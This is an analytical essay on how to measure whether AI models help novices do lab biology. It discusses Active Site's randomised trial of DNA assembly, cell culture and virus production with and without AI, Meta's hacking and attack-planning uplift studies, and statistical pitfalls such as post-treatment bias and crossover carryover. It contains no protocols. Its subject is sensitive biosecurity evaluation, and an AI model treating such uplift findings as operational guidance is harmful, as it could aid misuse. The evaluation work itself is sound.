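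## Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial

Apart from two small pilots, the studies so far tested what people could write down. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory trying to grow human cells, assemble DNA and make a harmless virus. About half had AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Active Site's post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised controlled trial of AI in biology.

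The team also published more about its control arm than RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic or Scale AI did. It blocked AI tools with firewalls, logged searches and time on websites, and recorded how far each person got in each task. At one critical step, choosing the materials for assembling DNA, the control arm did about as well as the AI arm. The published records do not show which sources the control arm relied on for that step.

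### The participants and their tasks

The team recruited around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment sites and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates in science or engineering. Their median score on a 30-point scale of prior laboratory experience was 3 in the control arm and 4 in the AI arm.

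A statistician outside the team randomly assigned 76 people to the internet-only arm and 77 to the AI arm. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions, and they attended 37 on average. The AI arm could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety classifiers off. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the 39, so most of the work relied on older models. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the random assignment, so the controls then spent eight weeks without tools they had just learned to use.

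The trial had five tasks. The warm-up was handling small volumes of liquid accurately. The three "core" tasks were growing cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. Active Site gave minimal instructions, so participants had to find protocols and work out which equipment they needed.

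However, the team supplied the laboratory and materials and treated the tasks as separate exercises. Participants did not have to buy anything or make the virus from the DNA they had assembled. The trial therefore measures skill at particular procedures and provides little evidence about whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

Participants submitted samples under coded identities, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both arms, so the staff who tested them did not know who had used a model. The team registered its main outcome in advance and finished its analysis plan before learning who was in which arm. These precautions are useful because one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body set up by AI developers and might welcome a finding of little uplift. The funders commented on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

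### What the controls could open

The team wrote down what "internet only" meant, which makes this the best-specified control condition of the main trials.

| Type of resource | Controls' access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, videos, suppliers' pages, search engines, image search | Yes | A real novice could easily use them |
| Databases of papers, preprint servers | Yes | Same |
| Online courses, open textbooks | Yes | Same |
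| Question-and-answer sites, forums, social media | Read only | Posting could bring in outside help |
| Chat rooms, messaging apps, email | No | They allow live outside help |
| Chatbots and AI answers in search results | No | The trial was testing AI |

Controls could read forum answers to other people's questions but could not post their own. A novice outside the trial could post a photograph of a failed experiment and wait for someone experienced to reply, which is about the closest thing on the ordinary web to asking a chatbot. The trial therefore compared AI models with searching, reading and watching, and controls might have done better if they could also have asked strangers for advice.

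Participants worked on Chromebooks and smartphones supplied by the study. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every AI tool the team knew of, but participants could still get around them by using their own phones on mobile data. The rules also banned studying the tasks outside sessions, though the team had little way to enforce this.

In the exit survey, four of the 76 controls said they had used an AI tool during the study, two of them once and two occasionally. Another 65 said they never had, and seven did not answer. The question did not cover whether the AI use was related to the laboratory tasks. Four people would hardly change the result for cell culture, where 42 controls succeeded. But only five controls completed all three core tasks, so it would matter if even one or two of them were among the four who used AI.

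The team monitored computer use with Veriato, commercial software that tracks activity on a device, and Webtime Tracker, a browser extension that measures time on websites. Together they recorded which programs and documents people used and how long each window was active. Participants also kept laboratory notebooks online, and the team had the AI arm's conversations with the models.

### Results at the bench

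Very few people completed all three core tasks, and there was no sign that AI helped. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Controls (of 76) | AI arm (of 77) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
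| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The bottom row shows the main outcome. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for 18.8 per cent of controls and 40.4 per cent of the AI arm to succeed. Given the actual rates, the team estimates that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant about 12 per cent of the AI arm succeeding.

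Cell culture gives the clearest evidence of a benefit. The AI arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than the controls', with an interval from 1.8 points worse to 28.1 points better (p = 0.059 on a one-sided test). The AI arm was also faster, and the difference in speed was statistically significant. Half of the AI arm had succeeded after about 31 days and a median of three attempts, compared with about 45 days and four attempts for the controls.

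Because the results were sparse, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks vary but are related. It estimates that AI made success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team designed this analysis after seeing the data. Active Site's post gives a slightly lower range, 0.69 to 2.4, without explaining the difference. With either range, the best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit remains possible and a threefold benefit looks unlikely.

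The post also says that the chance of completing the core tasks is the product of the chances for each one. That would be true if success at each task were independent of success at the others, but the results suggest that success was concentrated in a few people who were good at several things. Only people who had managed to keep cells growing could attempt virus production. Even allowing for that, if the 9 controls who made the virus and the 14 who assembled the DNA had been unrelated groups, fewer than two people would have been expected in both, but there were five. In the AI arm, about two would have been expected, and there were four.

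Those five control participants completed all three core tasks without the study's AI models, and the record of what they read and watched is probably the most interesting part of the control arm's log.

### A baseline that surprised the experts

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of controls and 27 per cent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks.

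Most of the attention has gone to the second number, because AI helped much less than people expected. But the forecasters also overestimated what novices could do with the internet, and the virologists were the most optimistic. Their median forecast for the controls was 30 per cent, more than four times the actual rate, while the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. The comparison is noisy because there were only 17 virologists, but someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times might overestimate how far a published protocol would get a beginner.

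The team's own planning figures show where the controls fell short:

| Core task | Expected for controls | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% |

The trial's paper says that controls did much better at cell culture than anticipated, because people had expected the task to depend on skills that beginners normally learn from a mentor. People may generally have expected worse results, but the sample size was based on an assumption about controls' cell culture performance that was almost exactly right. The assumptions for the other two tasks were far off.

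### A fifth of the cell-culture successes

Since cell culture is where the AI arm's lead was clearest, it is worth asking how many of its successes the lead accounts for. If *p*₁ is the AI arm's success rate and *p*₀ the controls', the excess share is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ = 1 − 55.3/68.8 ≈ 0.20

If the 77 people in the AI arm had succeeded at the controls' rate, about 43 would have succeeded. Instead, 53 did, and the extra ten or so are about 20 per cent of those 53. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate what share of cases of an illness among exposed people is due to the exposure.

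The excess share equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, so the interval for the risk ratio can be converted into one for the share. The result is wide, from −3 per cent to 38 per cent. A negative share has no meaning as a proportion of successes, but it indicates that AI might have slightly lowered the success rate.

The team also analysed the 128 people who used the tools they had and either attended at least 35 sessions or finished everything early. Among them, the share is about 22 per cent, with an interval from 2 to 38 per cent. The interval excludes zero, but this analysis drops 12 controls and 13 people from the AI arm, so the estimate for all 153 people should have priority.

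The share of the AI arm's successes that depended on AI may be higher than one in five, because that figure is net. AI may have helped some people while misleading others who would have succeeded without it. If it enabled 15 people to succeed and caused five to fail, the net gain would still be ten, but 15 of the 53 successes, or 28 per cent, would have depended on AI. Taken at face value, the two success rates are consistent with any share from 20 to 65 per cent. The top of that range is hard to believe, because it requires AI to have helped every person who would otherwise have failed and to have caused about 24 people to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Some harm is likely, though, given how often the models were wrong.

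### Searches and videos

The controls made more web searches than the AI arm, as expected from OpenAI's page counts. The totals do not show whether the controls searched more widely or got stuck more often.

The team added up active time on AI tools and on the most popular websites, and asked participants at the end which resources had helped. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model. The paper suggests that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as working without contaminating a sample or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This seems plausible, and it fits with the finding that 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, so they could not have used a model to check their cells for visible problems.

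But the ranking is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. The controls had no AI models to rate, so their answers tell us about videos but not how videos compare with AI. The AI arm divided its use among three companies' models, with OpenAI's producing about 42 per cent of the text, Google's 33 per cent and Anthropic's 26 per cent. If participants divided their praise in the same way, YouTube could rank above each model even if AI as a whole received more praise than YouTube.

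Controls who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.62 for each standard deviation of extra searching, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.67. The controls' average success rate was 55 per cent, so this corresponds to about 67 per cent for someone whose YouTube searching was one standard deviation above average.

This does not show that the videos caused the success. The team randomised access to AI, but participants chose how much to search. A determined participant would probably watch more videos and also take more care at the bench. Ability could have the same effect: a one-standard-deviation higher score on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with an odds ratio of 1.91, larger than the one for YouTube. Success may also have led to more viewing, since someone whose cells stayed alive had a reason to keep looking up the next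 step, while someone who had given up did not. And people who were stuck may have searched more, which would make useful videos look less useful than they were.

In the AI arm the corresponding odds ratio was only 1.08, but the interval runs from 0.52 to 2.30, and a direct test found no reliable difference between the arms (p = 0.38). These results therefore don't show that AI replaced whatever help the controls got from videos. To find out what videos contribute, researchers would have to randomly assign access to them.

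The amount of AI use is also hard to interpret. Participants generated between almost zero and 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models produce, but neither the amount of text nor the number of uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. According to the paper, this is evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use produces better results. The evidence is weak, though, because the participants who asked for the most help may have been the ones having the most trouble.

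### Choosing the materials

In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to work out what they needed before they could start. They had the designs of two finished products and of a set of ready-made pieces, only some of which were useful. They chose the pieces and chemicals and submitted a request for them. The team recorded when each person first submitted a request and when they first submitted a correct one.

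Access to AI led people to make their first request for materials sooner, but it didn't noticeably change how many people requested the correct materials or how quickly they did so.

A likely reason is that a chatbot will produce a complete, confidently worded list within a minute, while someone working from web pages has to assemble the list piece by piece and may hold off on requests until it makes sense. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) quotes Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If that happened here, early requests were often mistaken.

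This result comes closest in the trial to showing that people can pass a particular critical step without AI. Some controls identified the correct materials using only the web and what they already knew, at about the same rate as the AI arm. It is unknown whether they used suppliers' pages, papers, videos or careful reasoning from the designs. It is also unknown how many people in the AI arm got a wrong list from a model and then corrected it from a web page. Those people would have passed the step in the same way as the controls.

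Choosing correctly did not guarantee success. Eighteen controls and 22 people in the AI arm produced at least one acceptable product, but only 14 and 12 of them, respectively, went on to make both products without errors, so the AI arm fell behind at the last step after leading until then.

### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

The pattern in DNA assembly is typical of the wider results. The team divided the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps, with five each for cell culture, virus production and RNA measurement, and seven for DNA assembly. At every step except the last one in DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI arm than of the internet-only arm got at least that far.

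Active Site's post gives a different count, 16 of 17, and does not list the steps. It most likely counts only the three core tasks, which have 5 + 7 + 5 = 17 steps. The post also names the last step of DNA assembly as the one exception, so the two counts seem to describe the same result.

Those 21 leads are not independent evidence, because the same people attempted every task, as in OpenAI's study, and anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four. The first step of each task was reporting that one had started. If AI made people more willing to start, the AI arm would lead at the first step and would tend to keep some of that lead at later steps, even if the models didn't help with any of them.

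The team fitted a model to the furthest step each person reached. For each of the four tasks, they estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent that AI helped people get further, which is suggestive evidence of a benefit.

The count also depends on how the team defined the steps. In virus production, it had set an intermediate standard that was stricter than the corresponding step among the 22. Ten people in each arm met it, which is 13.2 per cent of the controls and 13.0 per cent of the AI arm. Under that standard, the AI arm would have led at 20 steps. The overall picture would not change, but some of the leads were small.

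### Poor advice or unskilled hands

The trial prompted an argument about why models that beat experts on written tests gave novices so little help. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The paper leans towards the related view that beginners cannot tell good answers from bad ones, do not know what to ask next, and learn manual skills better from videos.

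In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI arm's conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

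The outcome data fit their explanation quite well. Selecting materials is a desk exercise that needs no manual skill, and AI gave no clear advantage there. Cell culture depends heavily on technique, yet it was the core task at which the controls did best and the AI arm had its clearest lead. If tacit knowledge were the main barrier, one would expect the opposite. Tacit knowledge probably mattered more in the later stages of DNA assembly and virus production, where people with the correct materials still failed.

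Rodriguez and colleagues had transcripts to work from because a chatbot conversation leaves a full record of the question and the advice. For a comparison, the same experts would also need to check the pages the controls opened, since forums and videos contain mistakes too. Without that second check, the transcripts can show that the models were often wrong, but not whether they were wrong more often than the sources the controls relied on.

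### What the team published

The registration documents, statistical analysis plan, analysis code and random assignment program are all public, so outsiders can see how the team defined success and check each choice in the analysis. The paper's data availability statement does not list the raw search histories or browsing records.

The paper lists its detailed logs of platform use, search queries and prompting as one of its contributions. For the controls, the published figures are totals, such as the number of searches or the hours spent on a website over eight weeks, so they don't show which page helped with which step.

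The team probably has the data for a closer analysis. It knows when each person requested materials and submitted samples, and its software recorded activity by time. An analyst could compare the types of resource each control used in the sessions before a correct request with those used by people whose requests were wrong. Starting with the five who completed every core task would take much less work.

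### A repeat with newer models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The transcript analysis compares the advice of newer and older models and involves no new participants. Better advice would presumably have helped participants choose materials, but people with a better model would also have asked different questions and made different mistakes, so any estimate of the benefit is a guess. Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the trial.

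After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters in Parry and colleagues' follow-up survey gave a median prediction that 7 per cent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. If the controls stayed at 6.6 per cent, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even the 2030 difference. Researchers could still learn a good deal from a repeat of the same size by analysing the individual steps, where more people succeed, and logging which sources each person had open when they passed a step.

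## Testing whether controls reached the same step by another route

Active Site knew when each participant first requested the correct materials, but it did not publish what people had been reading beforehand. A trial that plans ahead can connect the two records at every critical step. The work has five parts:

1. List the critical steps before the trial begins.
2. Decide what counts as evidence that someone has passed each one.
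3. For each pass, trace back through the log to the source of the information.
4. Code the route by type of source.
5. Compare the arms on how many people passed each step, how soon and how reliably.

### Steps and evidence

Route tracing involves many small decisions, such as where one step ends and how far back in the log to look. Researchers who make these decisions after seeing the results can probably find some step at which the model seems to help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. It also sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05.

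To compare routes, it is better to define a step by what the person has achieved and record the method separately. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at Meta in which employees tried to break into practice computers. Participants reported when they had passed each of four steps, and the study lead checked their reports against the commands they had typed. The first step was to find the services running on the target. Some people tried to use a service they had not found with a network scanner, which did not count as a pass. This rule made marking consistent, but someone who had learned of the service another way could have been just as far along and still failed.

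The evidence also has to match the result that matters. In the Los Alamos pilot, researchers judged each day's work mainly by whether bacteria grew overnight. Three people in the AI arm passed all three days on the first attempt, but one of them turned out to have no detectable product. Anyone who traced that person's last pass to a source would have credited the source with a success that didn't happen.

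*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends choosing tasks that very few controls can complete, because uplift can't show up if most of them succeed. It suggests adding obstacles such as mislabelled samples where necessary. This approach may suit a small study of how a model helps people, but it would be a poor way to find out whether controls have other routes, because the researchers would have selected tasks on which those routes fail.

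### Finding the source

Suppose a control submits a correct list of parts at 11:20. An analyst looks back through the log for the earliest page that contained the necessary information, then marks later pages with the same information as possible confirmation. The analyst needs saved copies of the pages to do this.

The analyst should also grade the strength of the link between a page and the answer. A note copied from the page, or a change of answer immediately after reading it, is better evidence than the mere fact that the person opened it. The best evidence is a distinctive detail in the answer, such as a misprint, that appears on only one of the pages the person opened.

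A participant who found a page with the right information may have already known the answer. In *Investigating the role of internet-based educational application in the dental sciences*, clinicians and students gave 180 answers to clinical scenarios before searching online for evidence. After the search, 73 answers were right, and the same number came with a relevant source. Of the 73 right answers, 50 had been right before the search and 23 had changed from wrong to right. An analyst with only the search log might have credited the web with all 73 correct answers.

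Asking participants for their best guess before they search would catch many of these cases, but it might also change how they search. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* describes earlier research in which people who started with a strong hypothesis about a health question focused on verifying it. A trial should therefore ask for the guess in both arms.

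The coding scheme needs categories for types of web page, prior knowledge, help from staff, AI use and unknown routes. If analysts can't trace 30 per cent of the passes, they should report that figure rather than divide those passes among the identified routes.

Asking people afterwards which source helped them is a weak substitute for tracing. In Meta's study, 17 of the 31 security experts thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, although the experts as a group completed 6 per cent fewer steps with it. Across all participants, the correlation between time saved and believing the model had helped them reach their goals was only 0.04.

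### An invented trial with three steps

Imagine a trial with 100 people in each arm and three steps that everyone must pass in order.

| Step | AI arm passing | Controls passing | AI-arm pass rate among those who got that far | Control pass rate among those who got that far | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |

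The three step ratios multiply to the overall risk ratio:

1.2 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 1.5 = 15/10

This always works, because the number who passed each intermediate step appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. The ratios therefore divide the overall result among the steps. Here the AI arm gained an advantage over the control arm at the first and third steps but not at the second.

Of the 50 controls who passed the first step, 20 (40 per cent) used supplier pages, 15 used papers, 10 used videos and 5 used forums, according to the log. Controls therefore reached the step by other routes fairly often, with five passing for every six people who passed with the model.

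These numbers would not establish that the model helped. With 100 people in each arm, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.5 for the first ratio and from about 0.7 to 3.2 for the overall ratio. A trial would need about 650 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 60 and 50 per cent at the 0.005 threshold.

The Los Alamos pilot shows how quickly the denominators can shrink. On the first attempt, all five people in the AI arm and four of the five controls passed day one. Three of the five in the AI arm and one of the four remaining controls then passed day two. Everyone remaining passed day three. The step ratios are 1.25, 2.4 and 1.0, which multiply to 3, but the last ratio compares three people with one.

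Comparing speed requires a method that includes people who never complete the step. Average completion times leave them out, so an arm can look fast because its slow members gave up. Wan and colleagues estimated the share of people who had not yet completed a step at each minute, and compared the resulting curves. Speed can also differ when accuracy is the same. Lau, Coiera and colleagues (2010), in *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, cite earlier studies in which search engines organised around clinical tasks made searches faster without making decisions less accurate.

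Researchers can measure reliability by giving people who passed a step a second version of it. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 60 in the AI arm and 50 controls pass step one. If 54 of those 60 and 35 of those 50 pass the second version, the ratio between the arms rises from 1.2 to about 1.5. Some of the controls who failed the second version may have guessed correctly the first time, or copied an answer they did not understand.

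### If the supplier pages disappeared

Route counts don't show how many controls would have reached the step without one of the sources, because the log records only the route each person took. If the supplier pages vanished, the control count would not necessarily drop by 20 to 30, since some of the 20 people who used those pages might have gone on to find a paper or a video.

Between 30 and 50 controls pass, depending on how many of the 20 find another source. If the AI arm still has 60 passes, the first ratio is between 1.2 (60/50) and 2.0 (60/30). The log alone can't narrow that range, but a trial could by blocking supplier pages for a random half of the controls.

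The AI arm may be affected too, since it has internet access. If 15 of its 60 passes also came through supplier pages, its count without those pages would be between 45 and 60, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.0.

The effect on the final result is even harder to work out. Ten controls completed all three steps. If four of them had used supplier pages at step one and none of the four had found a replacement, only six would have finished and the overall ratio would have risen from 1.5 to 2.5. If all ten had used supplier pages, it's possible that none would have finished, which would leave the ratio undefined. Analysts need to follow each person through all the steps, because separate route totals for each step don't show which routes the finishers used.

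### Later steps compare different people

The step-two ratio of 1.0 compares the 60 people in the AI arm who passed step one with the 50 controls who did. Random assignment made only the original groups of 100 comparable, so the ratio does not by itself show that the model did not help at step two.

If the model helped ten weaker participants through step one, they would lower the AI arm's pass rate at step two, which could hide a real benefit there. Medical trials have the same difficulty when patients die before the final measurement. In an example from *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, age affects both whether patients survive for a year and their quality of life afterwards. A treatment that keeps more of the frail patients alive can appear to worsen the survivors' quality of life. In an uplift trial, skill could similarly affect performance at both steps.

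The simplest remedy is to compare everyone originally assigned to each arm. Thirty of the 100 people in the AI arm got past step two, compared with 25 of the 100 controls, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for step three is 1.5. These ratios estimate how having the model affects people's chances of getting at least that far. They count people who fell behind earlier as not having got there, which is reasonable when the question is how far people get, but they do not show whether the model helped at step two itself.

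Researchers can answer that question with the "segmented" tasks proposed in the Los Alamos paper. Participants who fail one segment still attempt the next, perhaps starting with materials that the researchers supply. All 100 people in each arm then try step two, so the comparison is fair again. This makes the trial somewhat less realistic, because many of them would never have reached that step on their own.

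### People who would pass either way

Principal stratification is a method for comparing later results when a trial can't give everyone a fresh start. It groups participants by what they would do in each arm, including the one they were not in. *The estimands framework* gives the example of an asthma trial focused on patients who would keep taking their treatment whether they received the drug or a placebo.

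At step one of the invented trial, there are four possible groups. The last column assumes that the model never causes anyone to fail.

| Group | With the model | With internet only | People per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass either way | Pass | Pass | 50 |
| Helped by the model | Pass | Fail | 10 |
| Harmed by the model | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| Fail either way | Fail | Fail | 40 |

The fair comparison at step two is between the 50 people in each arm who would pass step one with or without the model. In the control arm, these are the 50 who passed step one, and 25 of them passed step two. In the AI arm, 60 people passed step one, including ten who needed the model to pass. Thirty of the 60 passed step two, and anywhere from none to all ten of the people who needed the model could be among those 30.

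Between 20 and 30 of the 50 therefore passed step two with the model, compared with 25 without it, so the ratio for these people is between 0.8 and 1.2 before allowing for sampling error. The model could have had a modest benefit or harm even though the observed ratio is 1.0.

*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the same no-harm assumption about telecare's effect on survival, which seems reasonable for a service intended to improve well-being. The assumption is harder to defend for a chatbot. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models frequently gave novices incorrect advice in Active Site's trial, and some of those novices might have done better with a web page.

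If the model caused 10 people to fail step one, it must have helped 20 others pass to give the same totals, and only 40 people would pass with or without it. Of those 40, between 10 and 30 could have passed step two in the AI arm, and between 15 and 25 in the control arm. The ratio of AI-arm to control-arm passes could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0, so a modest amount of bad advice makes the result almost uninformative.

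Better data on the participants can narrow the range, but analysts can't identify the people who would pass in either arm, because they see each participant's outcome under only one treatment (*Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes*). They can instead use characteristics recorded before the trial to estimate how likely each person is to belong to that group. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* warns that such methods also rest on untestable assumptions, and recommends checking how much the answer changes when the assumptions change.

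### Grouping people by what they found

Using a resource log to compare only the people who found the right paper can reverse the result. A reader might make this comparison to try to hold searching constant and see whether the model helped with understanding.

Suppose nobody can succeed without a particular paper. Each arm has 100 people, of whom 20 are skilled. Fifteen of the skilled people can use the paper correctly, as can a quarter of the other 80. In the control arm, only the 20 skilled people find the paper, and 15 succeed. In the AI arm, the model leads the 20 skilled people to the paper, and 15 succeed. It also leads 20 of the less skilled people there, and 5 of them succeed. The AI arm has 20 successes, five more than the controls, and nobody did worse because of the model.

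Among people who found the paper, however, 75 per cent of controls succeeded, compared with only 50 per cent of the AI arm. The AI arm's rate was lower because the model gave the paper to more people who were likely to struggle with it, not because it made people worse at using the paper.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb, which is not to condition on anything the treatment may have affected. *Causal Inference* (2017) traces the warning to work by Cochran in 1957. Log analyses can easily break this rule because nearly everything in a log happens after assignment. For instance, comparing only people who used videos breaks it.

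Even if seventy people in each arm find the paper, they may be different kinds of people. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) shows that comparing such groups can mislead even when the treatment leaves the overall mix of groups unchanged. Without further assumptions, the data sometimes cannot rule out any possible value for the difference in effect between two such groups. Researchers who want to know whether good searchers benefit less from a model should test everyone's searching before assigning them to an arm.

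### How much of the effect comes from finding the source

Mediation analysis tries to divide a treatment's effect into a part that works through an intermediate event and a part that does not. In the paper example, that event is finding the paper. The goal is to estimate how many people in the AI arm would have succeeded if they had kept the model but found the paper only in cases where they would have found it as controls.

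The true answer there is 15. The model's whole benefit of five percentage points came from finding the paper, and none came from better understanding. But analysts don't know who is skilled. They see that 20 per cent of controls found the paper, compared with 40 per cent of the AI arm, and that half of those in the AI arm used it correctly. A naive calculation would be:

- Through finding the paper: (40% − 20%) × 50% = 10 points
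- Through everything else: 20% × (50% − 75%) = −5 points

The two parts add up to the correct total of five points, but the calculation doubles the benefit of finding the paper and shows a harm from everything else when there was none.

The mistake comes from assuming that people who found the paper and people who didn't are alike once analysts adjust for what they measured. Random assignment can't guarantee this, and the assumption fails here because skill affects both finding the paper and using it. The usual methods also assume that the model doesn't change some other shared cause, such as confidence, which might make people both search longer and work more carefully. The log must also correctly identify who found the paper.

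A good test of skill before the trial would fix the problem in this example, because analysts could do the calculation separately for skilled and less skilled people. Randomly giving some people the paper would be more convincing. Scale AI and SecureBio gave it to everyone in their Long-Form Virology exercise, so they had no group without it for comparison.

### Meta's two-stage hacking study

Some of these problems are easier to handle if the same people work both with and without the model. Wan and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3 405B. They tested 62 employees, half with experience in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each had an hour to break into one practice computer using a search engine, then an hour to break into a different one using both a search engine and an unmoderated version of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)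 also reports uplift results from this study.

The novices completed 32 steps without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent. None completed all four steps in either hour. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer steps with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts).

The team randomised which computer people attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the computers could not easily explain the result. But everyone worked without the model first, so the comparison combines the effect of the model with the effect of being in the second hour.

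Those effects could have improved or worsened results in the second hour. People may have learned techniques in the first hour, and with a break of only five to ten minutes they were already warmed up for the second. They may also have been tired, or hurrying because a session had run late and they had a meeting. If practice alone would have raised the novices' total from 32 to 36, the model would have multiplied the total by 39/36, or about 1.1. If tiredness would have lowered it to 28, the ratio would be about 1.4. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the model's effect from chance and bias.

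The design does have an advantage for measuring speed, because it compares the same people in both conditions rather than two different groups who reached the step. Novices who reached the same step in both hours took an average of 9 minutes 12 seconds less with the model. Practice could still explain the time saved, and the figure applies only to people able to reach the step twice.

Wan and colleagues used records of typed commands to establish when participants passed each step, but they describe no log of participants' web searches. Their data can therefore show that a novice found a weakness without the model, but not whether the idea came from a forum, a software manual or memory.

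Meta's separate study of chemical and biological attack planning assigned different two-person teams to the AI and control conditions and gave each team six hours to write a plan. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the AI teams had models with web search, code tools and hundreds of preloaded scientific papers. Control teams had to find such papers themselves. The study found no significant uplift. If it had, nobody could have separated the model's effect from that of the preloaded papers. Experts scored four stages of each plan, but the published result combines them, so it doesn't show at which stages the control teams matched or trailed the AI teams.

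### Crossover trials with experts

A crossover trial randomises the order of the conditions, which fixes the most obvious weakness of Meta's hacking study. Half the participants start with the internet alone and half start with the model, then they switch and do a different task of similar difficulty. One proposal, prompted by Active Site's results, is to use this design for experts after grouping them by degree and years of experience. Each expert would be compared with themselves, rather than a new postdoctoral researcher being compared with a professor who has twenty years in virology.

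A crossover can be much more precise than a trial with separate arms and the same number of people, which matters because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. If scores vary equally in both conditions and a person's scores on the two tasks have correlation *r*, a crossover needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 experts in a crossover could give as precise an estimate as 100 in separate arms.

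What people learn in the first session is more troublesome, because they take it into the second. Let *τ* be the effect of the model and *π* the ordinary effect of going second. Let *c*ₘ be the extra benefit that earlier use of the model brings to later work without it, and *c*ᵢ the extra benefit that earlier internet-only work brings to later work with the model. The score with the model minus the score without it is then:

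- Internet first: *τ* + *π* + *c*ᵢ
- Model first: *τ* − *π* − *c*ₘ
- Average of the two: *τ* + (*c*ᵢ − *c*ₘ)/2

Averaging the two orders cancels the ordinary effect of going second, but it cancels the lasting benefits of each condition only if they are equal. Suppose the model adds 10 points and going second adds 5. What people learned from the model adds another 8 to their later internet-only score, while internet-only work has no extra effect. The model score minus the internet-only score is then 15 in the group that started with the internet only and −3 in the group that started with the model. The average of 6 understates the model's true effect by 4 points. Meta's study had only the group that started with the internet, so even the ordinary effect of going second remained in its result.

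Researchers can check for carryover between sessions by comparing the arms in the first session alone, before anyone has switched. This comparison is free of carryover but less precise than the full crossover. Researchers can also choose second tasks that need different knowledge, although tasks that are too different may not be equally difficult.

A crossover also helps with route tracing, because it can show whether an expert who used a paper without the model stopped opening papers when they had the model, or used the model to find better ones. With roughly 100 experts available, separate arms would probably be a safer way to estimate the size of the uplift, and a smaller crossover could show how people change their routes.

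### An expert search for missed sources

When controls fail a step, researchers can't tell from the log whether the controls missed a useful source or there was none to find. An expert search before the trial can help. Several specialists look for a page that would get someone past each step, using the same web, time limit and recording software as the controls. They should not see any model's answer first.

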